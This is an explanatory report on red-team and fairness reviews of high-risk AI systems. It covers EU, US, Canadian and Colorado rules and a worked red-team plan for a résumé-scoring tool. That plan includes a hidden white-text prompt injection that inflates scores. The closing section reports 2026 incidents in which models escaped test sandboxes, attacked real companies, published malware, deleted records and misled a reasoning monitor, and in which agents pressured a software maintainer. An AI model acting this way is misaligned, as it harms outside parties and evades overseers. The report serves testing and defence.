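# Red-team and fairness reviews of the highest-risk AI systems

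## The two reviews and the systems that must have them

Before an organisation releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system that could do serious harm, it may put the system through two reviews. A red-team review is a planned search for ways the system fails or causes harm, in which people or software act as adversaries or careless users. In a fairness review, reviewers measure whether the system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people and judge whether any difference is justified. The members of each group usually share a protected characteristic, meaning an attribute such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

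The term "red team" comes from military exercises, where it meant the people who played the enemy. Computer security specialists borrowed it, and AI developers borrowed it from them. Fairness reviews come from employment law, since American regulators and courts were comparing the hiring rates of different groups long before employers used software to score résumés.

Both reviews take time and money, so few organizations would run them on a low-risk system such as a spam filter. They matter most for the highest-risk tier, the AI systems that a law, government or company subjects to its strictest checks short of a ban. This tier usually includes hiring and credit tools, many systems that public authorities use, and the most capable general-purpose models.

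### One tool, reviewed twice

An employer might screen job applications with a tool that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. The employer supplies a job description and the résumés. The model scores each application from 0 to 100 and adds a one-line explanation, and recruiters interview the highest-scoring applicants.

A red-teamer tests this résumé-scoring tool as a dishonest applicant might. She hides a sentence in white text on the white page of a weak résumé, telling the model to award full marks. If the score jumps from 35 to 95, she has a finding, which is one documented flaw with a severity rating and the evidence needed to reproduce it. She may also act as a careless user and submit a badly scanned two-column résumé to see whether the tool mixes up the dates of two jobs. In both cases she wants to know whether a harmful result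 can happen at all, so one success is enough.

A fairness reviewer needs a large number of ordinary applications rather than trick inputs, and compares the results across groups. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the tool puts forward 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome, is 20% for men and 14% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so for women it is 0.70. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, flags any ratio below 0.8. The reviewer still has to ask whether the criteria behind the gap are relevant to the job.

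Neither review can replace the other. A tool that resists every hidden instruction may still pass 14% of women and 20% of men. Applicants may still be able to get an interview by hiding instructions in white text, even if the tool's selection rates are identical. The reviews overlap somewhat, because a red-teamer can change the name on a résumé and find that the score drops. But since she was searching for such a case, finding one is little evidence of how often it happens across a thousand applicants. A fairness reviewer can miss rare failures, because a failure that ruins one application in ten thousand barely changes a selection rate.

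### How a system lands in the highest-risk tier

Most schemes sort systems by what people use them for. Under the European Union's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, a system can be classed as "high-risk" in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) summarises the list, which covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The employment entry names software that analyses and filters job applications, so it covers the screening tool. The second is through product safety law, which applies to AI that serves as a safety component of a product such as a medical device.

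An Annex III system does not count as high-risk if it only does narrow procedural or preparatory work and poses no significant risk. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, such as a tool that scores applicants on their personal histories.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the Act's definitions, anyone who puts a system into service under their own name is also a provider, so an employer that builds its own screening tool is both provider and deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions with this year's changes marked.

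The same Act has a separate tier for general-purpose models, which it classifies by capability, regardless of how customers later use them. A model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

US federal agencies work under a different test, set out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo better known as M-25-21. Under the memo, agencies must treat AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to employment. Some uses, including pre-employment screening, are presumed to be high-impact. Before deploying a high-impact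 system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment that covers data quality, effects on civil rights, and planned measures against harms such as unlawful discrimination. Someone inside the agency who had no part in development must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. An agency without access to the vendor's code or model must test from outside, for instance by querying the service and observing the outputs.

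These minimum practices don't explicitly include red-teaming or a comparison of selection rates, so an agency could satisfy them with thorough versions of both reviews or with much less. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing.

M-25-21 remains in force, and agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow it, but how far it covers hiring tools is now disputed. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), advised agencies in August that AI support for résumé screening is generally not high-impact. The argument depends on whether the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. On Kupor's reading, it is not if an official independently examines the application, weighs the AI's reasoning and reaches a conclusion from the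 record, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. Kupor added that a human signature alone is not enough, and that agencies must treat a tool as high-impact where officials in practice ratify what it produces.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries pointed out that a tool that assesses candidates and recommends some of them will probably have a large bearing on who gets the job, yet may not be subject to the minimum safeguards. Much depends on whether recruiters reread the applications themselves. An official may well reread all of them if there are eight, but probably not if there are eight hundred and the tool was bought to avoid that work, and the paperwork could look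 much the same in both cases. Even when a tool is labeled low-impact, agencies must verify before deployment that it applies veterans' preference correctly and meets disability access rules.

Canada grades its federal systems more finely. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels, based on how severe its effects are and how hard they are to undo. Level I decisions have little or no impact, with brief and reversible effects, while Level IV decisions have very high impact, with irreversible and perpetual effects. At every level, departments must test for unintended bias before launch. From Level II upward they also need a review by qualified experts, and at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

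AI companies have also drawn up tiers, again by capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. Before OpenAI releases a model that has reached High, it must judge the safeguards sufficient, based partly on red-team testing. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published similar thresholds. OpenAI's framework does not track discrimination, so a model can meet the framework's requirements without anyone having measured how it treats different groups.

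The company that made the screening tool's underlying language model may have red-teamed it hard to see whether it would help with weapons and cyberattacks, but it didn't check whether hidden white text on a résumé can get an applicant an interview. Whoever turned the model into a hiring product is responsible for testing that.

### What EU law requires of the tests

Three articles of the Act contain the duties closest to the two reviews, though its testing rules for high-risk systems don't use the words "red team".

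Article 9 covers risk management. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have already defined. The thresholds must suit the system's intended purpose, but the article gives no numbers, so providers have to choose their own. The provider of the screening tool, for example, could decide what impact ratio it will tolerate and how often a hidden instruction may succeed. Providers also use the tests to identify which risk measures the system needs, and the risk that remains after those measures must be acceptable.

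The same article provides the clearest basis for red-teaming because it requires providers to evaluate the risks that arise under "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as in normal use. The definition, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. It is highly foreseeable that some applicants will try to game a screening tool and that some will have AI assistants write their résumés.

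Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. This is narrower than a fairness review because it covers only the data. Even if the data looks balanced, the finished tool can still favour one group, perhaps because it scores unbroken careers higher. Detecting this requires examining the tool's outcomes. The legal ground for doing so is Article 9, which covers risks to fundamental rights, among others.

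Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must withstand errors, inconsistencies and attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't prescribe a test method, but it is hard to see how a provider could show that its tool resists such attacks without attacking it, so in practice Article 15 calls for something like a red-team review.

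Article 55 of the Act explicitly requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. It does not require a bias examination like the one in Article 10.

### What applies in December 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026.

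The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them less than a week before that date through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July. According to White & Case, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, then, the provider of a screening tool has no duty under the AI Act to run any of the tests in Articles 9, 10 and 15. EU discrimination and data protection law still binds the employers who use the tool.

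The official reason for the delay is that companies could not yet know what compliance would require, because many of the technical standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were still unfinished as the original date approached. This is a fair point about certification but a weaker reason to postpone testing, since Article 9 leaves the choice of metrics to the provider and a company can try hidden instructions on its own product before the standards are finished. Supporters of the wider reform also complained that the AI rules overlap with existing product laws. Michael McNamara, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, accepted that overlapping rules can be hard for companies to manage, but warned that moving AI rules into those product laws could lead to deregulation.

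Critics worry more about the systems released during the sixteen-month delay than about the delay itself. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) described the problem before the law passed. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply in 2030 regardless, but private ones have no such deadline. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of hiring software, which "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if a provider markets it before 2 December 2027. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament, saw an incentive to release the riskiest products first, since those carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, expected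 some companies to do so. The group's own count showed that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's recitals equate it in substance with "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider's first conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Tools that run on language models change often, and a provider that swaps in a new model every few months might trigger the rule soon after the deadline. But a tool from before the deadline may never have had a conformity assessment, in which case there is nothing to compare the change with. Providers have an interest in reading the phrase narrowly, and regulators and courts have not yet settled its meaning.

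### Colorado drops its duty before it applies

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have owed a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the repeal on 14 May 2026, after delays had kept the law from taking effect. Along with the duty of care, the repeal removed requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the state's attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

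The replacement law is mainly about notice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says it takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, including by ranking people. An applicant whom the screening tool helped to reject would be entitled to an explanation within 30 days, could have wrong data corrected, and could ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. The law's test is broader than the federal "principal basis" test, because a tool can materially influence a decision that a human justifies independently. However, developers of the tools it covers have no duty to test them. They must tell deployers about "known" limitations and risks, but a developer that never runs a fairness review will know of fewer to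 disclose.

The repeal had several causes. Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the original law, and when he signed its replacement he spoke of the minimum regulation that achieves the best outcome, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time. Industry had also strongly opposed it. xAI sued in April, claiming that the law violated free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. EPIC objects that the new law drops important safety and testing requirements, exempts many of the industries likely to use such tools, and bans private lawsuits.

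Discrimination remains illegal in Colorado. If an automated tool contributes to it, courts will divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault, so both still have some reason to test the tool.

### The federal retreat on disparate impact

In the United States that reason has long rested on the doctrine of disparate impact. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately shuts out a protected group, even if nobody intended it, unless the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. A fairness review measures this kind of effect. Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, from 2021 to 2025. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) described women who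 had applied to a trucking company, many of whom had already done the work successfully. The company had no evidence that the test they failed was related to driving a truck, and the EEOC used disparate-impact law to win them relief.

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact doctrine since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order mainly directs all agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact rules, and also requires a review of pending investigations and lawsuits. The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to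 hire by race to avoid unequal numbers. On this view, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or serves a valid business purpose, while a person who sues must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and name an alternative that works equally well with less unequal results.

Burrows rejects the premise, arguing that the law protects workers of every race and sex and forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer with a job-related test has nothing to fear and no reason to hire by quota. The two sides disagree partly about how employers react to legal risk. If proving that a test is job-related is slow and expensive, a cautious company might adjust its hiring numbers instead, as the Justice Department fears. If the proof is manageable, the same legal pressure leads the company to check whether its screening tool predicts job performance, which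 is the effect Burrows wants to keep. The Justice Department's announcement includes no measurements of how often employers adjust their numbers, and one trucking case does not establish that they check their tools.

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, written by a law firm for employers, stresses that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, and that it binds only the EEOC. Private lawsuits and state-law claims continue, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) also notes. But federal agencies are moving away from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. OPM has removed references to them from the federal government's own hiring regulations, and the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of them. National Law Review (2026)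 gave projected dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. Employers would then lose the EEOC's standard account of how to justify a test that produces unequal results, though they could still have to justify such a test in court.

The firmest US rules on fairness reviews for companies that sell or use hiring tools are now state and local. New York City forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year and the impact ratios have been published. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, which took effect in October 2025, do not require an audit, but they count anti-bias testing or its absence as evidence when an applicant sues for discrimination. The quality of the testing, how recent it was, its results and the employer's response to them also count.

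## How a red-team review is carried out

The laws and policies above call for testing, but they leave open how to attack a system. Review teams take their methods from published guides instead. The newest is the OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which came out in October. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described its eight phases when a draft went out for comment in July:

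1. Planning: agree on the goals, the team and the rules.
2. Reconnaissance: learn from outside how the system behaves and what defends it.
3. Surface mapping: chart every point where someone could reach or influence the system.
4. Exploitation: carry out the attacks.
5. Persistence: check whether an attack's effects outlast one session, or push the system into actions it should not take.
6. Impact: work out what data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread.
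7. Reporting: score the results in a way that others can reproduce.
8. Remediation: turn each successful attack into a repeatable test and a monitoring rule.

For the résumé-scoring tool, the fifth phase would include checking whether one doctored résumé can change the scores of later applicants.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has fifteen steps, five each for preparation, attack, and reporting and repair. It follows much the same order as the OWASP manual, but most of OWASP's phases concern the attack. Most of the Japanese steps cover the work before and after it, such as setting budgets, contracting outside testers, and deciding whom to alert in an emergency. The OWASP manual will probably be more useful to experienced security testers, and the Japanese guide to a company commissioning its first review.

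### Scope and harms

The testers and the organisation that owns the system first agree in writing on what to test, for how long, and what is off limits. Security specialists call this agreement the rules of engagement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI teams adopt the practice. Under its proposal, the host organisation sets the goals and gives reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and the testers stay within the agreed bounds and report what they find. The protection matters because leading AI companies' usage policies often offer none, even to well-meaning researchers.

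The agreement should also list the harms that the team will look for, since "red-teaming" can refer to many kinds of testing. A vendor could spend an afternoon trying to get its hiring tool to write insults and then truthfully tell customers that it had red-teamed the product. A written list would at least let customers see which harms the team did not look for. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature and warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They also drew up a set of questions for teams to settle in advance.

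The list of possible failures depends on what the system is for. With the applicant-screening tool, an unqualified applicant might manipulate the score, or a qualified one might lose points because the software misread a file. One applicant's details might appear in the explanation of another's score. Scores might also change with the applicant's name, though testing for bias needs its own methods. For a general-purpose model, the list would include helping users with weapons and cyberattacks.

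### Who might cause the harm

For each harm, the team does threat modelling, which means describing the people who might cause it, including what they want, what they know, and how much time and money they have. Sinha and colleagues want these descriptions to be specific and to draw on evidence about real attackers, because testing is expensive and nobody can try every attack. They think AI red teams often skip this step. For example, critics of research on getting chatbots to produce forbidden text complain that researchers seldom consider whether a web search would turn up the same material, which would make the flaw of little use to an attacker.

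Most applicants who want to game a screening tool will have no security training, perhaps an hour to spare, and some advice from social media, so the team should spend more time on simple tricks than on attacks that would take a specialist a month. A recruiter who wants to help a friend, by contrast, can rewrite the job description to fit the friend's résumé.

Many failures happen without bad intent. A recruiter in a hurry pastes in last year's job description. An applicant submits a photo of a paper résumé, or lets an AI assistant fill the page with phrases from the job advert. A team that considers only attackers will miss these failures, which may do more damage over a year of hiring than deliberate attacks.

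### The version to test and the access testers get

Testers should work on the version the organisation intends to release, including its model, instructions, file converter and screen layout, because changing any of these can affect the results. They also have to decide where to test it. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes between the live system, a staging environment (a near copy for final checks) and the development environment. Testing on the live system is the most realistic option, but it can slow the service for users, and if the system learns from what people type, the attacks may damage it. Testing on a copy avoids both problems, though the copy may not behave exactly like the original.

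Testers also choose whether to leave the safeguards on. Testing without them shows what the underlying model can do, while testing with them shows whether the product prevents it. Anthropic runs its cybersecurity evaluations without the misuse filters that ship with its products because it wants to know what the model can do, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither result can replace the other, because a model that does something dangerous without its filters may be safe to sell with them, and a product that passes with its filters on may be relying on a single filter.

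A model that can only produce text may be harmless in a test but much more dangerous once it can send email, so testers need to give it the tools it will have in use.

Testers' level of access also varies. In a black-box test they know only what an outsider would know, which is closest to a real attack. In a white-box test they also see the design and the internal settings, which saves time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave US and UK government testers direct access to its filters' scores, so that they could concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". It also reports that longer collaborations turned up more complex flaws. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, since a tester who sees only "blocked" or "not blocked" learns little from a failed attempt.

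A company that rents its language model from an AI developer usually can't get white-box access to the model. It can still give its testers everything it built around the model, which is where many of a hiring tool's flaws will be.

### People, specialists and software

Most guides recommend a mix of methods. In open-ended probing, a skilled tester tries something, reads the response and decides what to try next. Real attackers work in much the same way, and this is how testers find flaws nobody had thought to list. But the results depend heavily on the tester, and one person can make only a limited number of attempts in a day.

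Subject experts can recognise harm that a security tester would miss. Sinha and colleagues suggest using psychologists to test for mental health risks, and chemists or virologists to test whether a system gives help with weapons. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft also works with universities and regional experts. An experienced recruiter testing the screening tool might notice that the model treats a nursing qualification from another country as no qualification, while a security tester would see a normal score with a fluent explanation. But the recruiter may not know that a file can contain hidden text.

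Automated tools run through a stored collection of known attacks. They are quick and repeatable, and they let a team test far more than it could by hand. Microsoft's red team, which has reviewed more than a hundred generative AI products, built an open-source tool called PyRIT after the number of products made fully manual testing impractical. But these tools try only the attacks in their collection, which are not tailored to the system under review. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, they also report many attacks as successful when they were not, so people have to check the results.

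The institute therefore recommends carrying out the review in three steps. The team first runs a broad automated scan to see which kinds of attack have any success. Experts then verify those results and adapt the attacks to the system under review. Finally, they try the adapted attacks on the whole system, adjusting their approach as they see how it responds.

AI agents fall somewhere between the tools and the people. Given a goal, an agent writes its own attacks and sometimes finds a route that experts had not considered. In March 2025, the institute regarded agents as a supplement that needed a fair amount of tuning. In the 2026 incidents described below, however, models kept up attacks on their own for 10 to 34 hours, so a team planning a review now can hand much more of the probing to agents. The team still needs people to decide whether a result matters, as well as much stronger containment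 for the test.

### The whole system as well as the model

Applicants and recruiters deal with the language model only as part of a larger product. One program turns a file into text, another adds the job description, the model produces a score, and a person decides what to do with it. A flaw can arise at any of these steps or between them. For example, the file converter might drop the second page of long résumés, so that the most experienced applicants are scored on only part of their work history. Tests on the model alone would miss this if it gives sensible scores to the text it receives.

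The people and procedures around the system also matter. A manipulated score does far more damage if recruiters look only at the top twenty applications, and a tester can find out whether they do by watching them work for a morning.

Two papers from 2025 agree that AI red teams concentrate too much on models, but they disagree about the remedy. Sinha and colleagues regard AI red-teaming as a branch of ordinary security testing, because attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it is in the AI or in the software around it. To show that the two fields are separate, they cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional security red-teaming. None of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component, and the AI papers did not report stages such as planning with the host or scanning for weak points. Published research is an imperfect guide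 to what company teams do, since papers rarely cover routine work such as planning meetings. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two groups have had little contact.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that the security world has already narrowed the idea of red-teaming too much. The paper treats red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should involve managers, lawyers and subject experts as well as technical staff, at seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. A red team at inception would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. In the paper's view, testing only what a company has already built comes too late for such questions.

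The two approaches would produce different reviews of the screening tool. A security team would attack the upload page, the file converter and the link to the personnel database. Majumdar and colleagues would also have had someone ask, before the company spent any money, whether a score from 0 to 100 is a sensible way to compare a career-changer with a recent graduate. Such early questions take little effort to ask and can prevent the most expensive mistakes. However, an outsider can tell whether an attack worked more easily than whether anyone asked these questions seriously. The organisation needs the security team's kind of result to decide on release, and it will get more from that testing if someone has already challenged the design.

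Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the view that the fields shouldn't be merged because AI differs enough from other software that security habits would impose the wrong structure while the technology is still changing quickly. They reply that attackers will combine weaknesses in AI with weaknesses in other software. This is persuasive for hidden instructions and stolen data, but less so for a tool that undervalues foreign qualifications, where there is no attacker to imitate.

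### A test plan for the screening tool

A plan for a small review can fit on one page. This one is for an imaginary provider with two weeks and a modest budget.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Version | The release candidate, with its model, instructions, file converter and recruiter screen frozen for the two weeks |
| Environment | A separate copy with invented applicants and no link to email, calendars or the live applicant database |
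| Harms | Manipulated scores; points lost through misread files; one applicant's data in another's explanation; scores that change with a name (pass to the fairness reviewers) |
| People who might cause them | An applicant with an hour to spare; an applicant using an AI writing assistant; a hurried recruiter; a recruiter helping a friend |
| Access | Days 1 to 3: the upload page only. After that: the instructions, logs and file converter |
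| Open-ended probing | Two testers for five days |
| Expert sessions | Two recruiters and one disability access specialist, one day each |
| Automated testing | 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ in one respect, with each résumé scored five times |
| What counts as a failure | A score that crosses the interview cut-off of 80, in either direction, with no change in qualifications; any leak of personal data |
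| Off limits | Real applicants' data, staff accounts, the model developer's own systems |
| Stop and call | Any contact with an outside system or any real personal data. The engineering director takes the call |
| Output | Urgent findings the same day; full report three days after testing ends |

The row that defines failure takes the most thought. If the team fills it in after seeing the results, it will be tempted to call a 15-point jump normal variation because the release date is close. The automated tests also need this definition to count failures.

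The plan includes a disability access specialist because a screening tool may misread some documents for reasons unrelated to the applicant's abilities, such as a layout that assistive software produced. Two security testers could easily work for five days without testing a document like that.

Sometimes a team decides not to run a test because it would be unethical or illegal. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises including these scenarios in the report anyway if they are high-risk. Otherwise, a reader may assume that the system passed.

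### From log to finding

Testers record the exact input and output as they go, along with the time, the version and the settings. With automated tools, this mostly means switching on logging. For manual work, the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests routing the testers' traffic through a program that keeps a copy, and taking screenshots of successful attacks. Whoever fixes the flaw will need these records to repeat the attack and see whether it still works.

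Next, the team tries to reproduce each result. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so neither a single success nor a single failure to repeat it proves much. The testers run the attack several times and also run an unaltered version of the input. Without this comparison, they might attribute a high score to a hidden instruction when the score would have been high anyway.

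The reviewers then merge duplicate findings. If one tester manipulates a score with a PDF and another does the same with a Word file, the cause is probably the same, and the reviewers should write one finding with two examples. A scanned résumé that loses a job date belongs in a separate finding, even though it also changes a score. Unmerged duplicates exaggerate the number of problems, but merging too much is worse, because an engineer may fix the PDF route and close the whole entry. To avoid this with weaknesses that have no complete fix, Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the general weakness as a class and each particular attack as an instance of it.

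The write-up needs enough detail for someone who wasn't there. This is how the finding about hidden text might look, with invented numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Hidden text in a résumé raises the applicant's score |
| Version | Release candidate, test copy |
| What the testers tried | They took résumés of unqualified invented applicants and added text that addressed the model and that a recruiter could not see. The files are in the restricted log |
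| Result | Scores rose from below 50 to above the interview cut-off of 80. The one-line explanation praised experience that the applicant did not have |
| How often | 62 of 200 attempts (40 résumés, five attempts each), against 0 of 200 with the same résumés unaltered |
| Who is harmed | Honest applicants who lose interview places; the employer, which interviews the wrong people |
| Would anyone notice? | Probably not. No alert went off, and the explanation looked normal |
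| Severity | High: it takes no special skill, changes who gets an interview, and is hard to spot |
| Possible remedy | Compare the text that the model receives with the text visible on the page, and send mismatches to a person |
| Owner | Head of document processing, to reply within five working days |

The attack success rate here is 31%. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks for an entry on whether anyone would notice, and in this case that entry makes the finding much more serious. The provider may have been counting on recruiters to catch odd scores, but the attack that raises a score also supplies a plausible reason for it.

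The owner should be a named person or post. "The engineering team" tends to mean that everyone expects someone else to deal with it.

In the Japanese procedure, the testers first describe the risk to the system. The managers responsible for the product then write a final report on what that risk means for the business. This makes sense because testers seldom know business details such as how many people the company is about to hire. It also gives managers a chance to play down the findings, so the testers' report should stay on file. A serious and urgent flaw should be reported to the people concerned at once, without waiting for either report.

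If the weakness is in the rented model, the finding needs to be shared more widely, because other customers of the same developer probably have the same weakness, and sometimes other developers do too. Sinha and colleagues give the example of researchers who found a way to extract training data from an OpenAI model. The researchers told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Access to the full report, however, needs to be tightly controlled, because it amounts to instructions for attacking the product.

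After the last test, someone has to delete the testers' temporary accounts and re-enable any defences the team had turned off, steps that are easy to forget.

### Containing the test

A red team deliberately provokes harmful behaviour, so it has to keep any harm inside the test. This containment failed repeatedly in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

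The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide secret data on a fictional network and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the environment. The instructions also didn't limit where the models could look.

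In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked it. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

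Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said it found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information. In September, however, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search missed. To be more certain, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

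The evidence had been in the logs for up to seven months before anyone looked at them. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked the internet connection before the tests or watched the runs as they happened. Anthropic accepts that either precaution could have helped.

In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. Clear instructions about scope are therefore worth writing, but a team can't rely on them to keep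 a model within that scope.

A correct internet setting would not solve everything either, because some testers want models to have access. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately enabled it so that the models would work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. They ran seven models 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. According to Out-Law, the institute's technical report lists as one possible contributing factor that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

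A realistic test gives a better estimate of what an attacker could do with the model. But in these tests the model was the attacker, and the people who maintain public software had not agreed to take part. If a team needs internet access, it could allow only a short list of addresses or build replicas of the relevant sites. Both make the test less realistic, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is an attack on someone outside the test.

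Anthropic paused external cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models for several weeks and resumed it by the end of August. *Anthropic详解7·30安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the changes. The company had relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only barrier, and has now added others. Software monitors each run for signs that the model is probing the boundary or has reached the internet, and can block an action before it takes effect, end the run and alert staff. Anthropic has also moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation, and has unreleased models try to escape so that its engineers can fix the gaps first. Separately, an automated search of recent internal test transcripts found some faulty settings that models had exploited, which the company is fixing.

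A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read this reasoning after a run, on the records of the incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true too. The live blocking system did catch the behaviour. A team is safer if at least one of its alarms relies on evidence that the model's statements can't affect, such as a record of network traffic.

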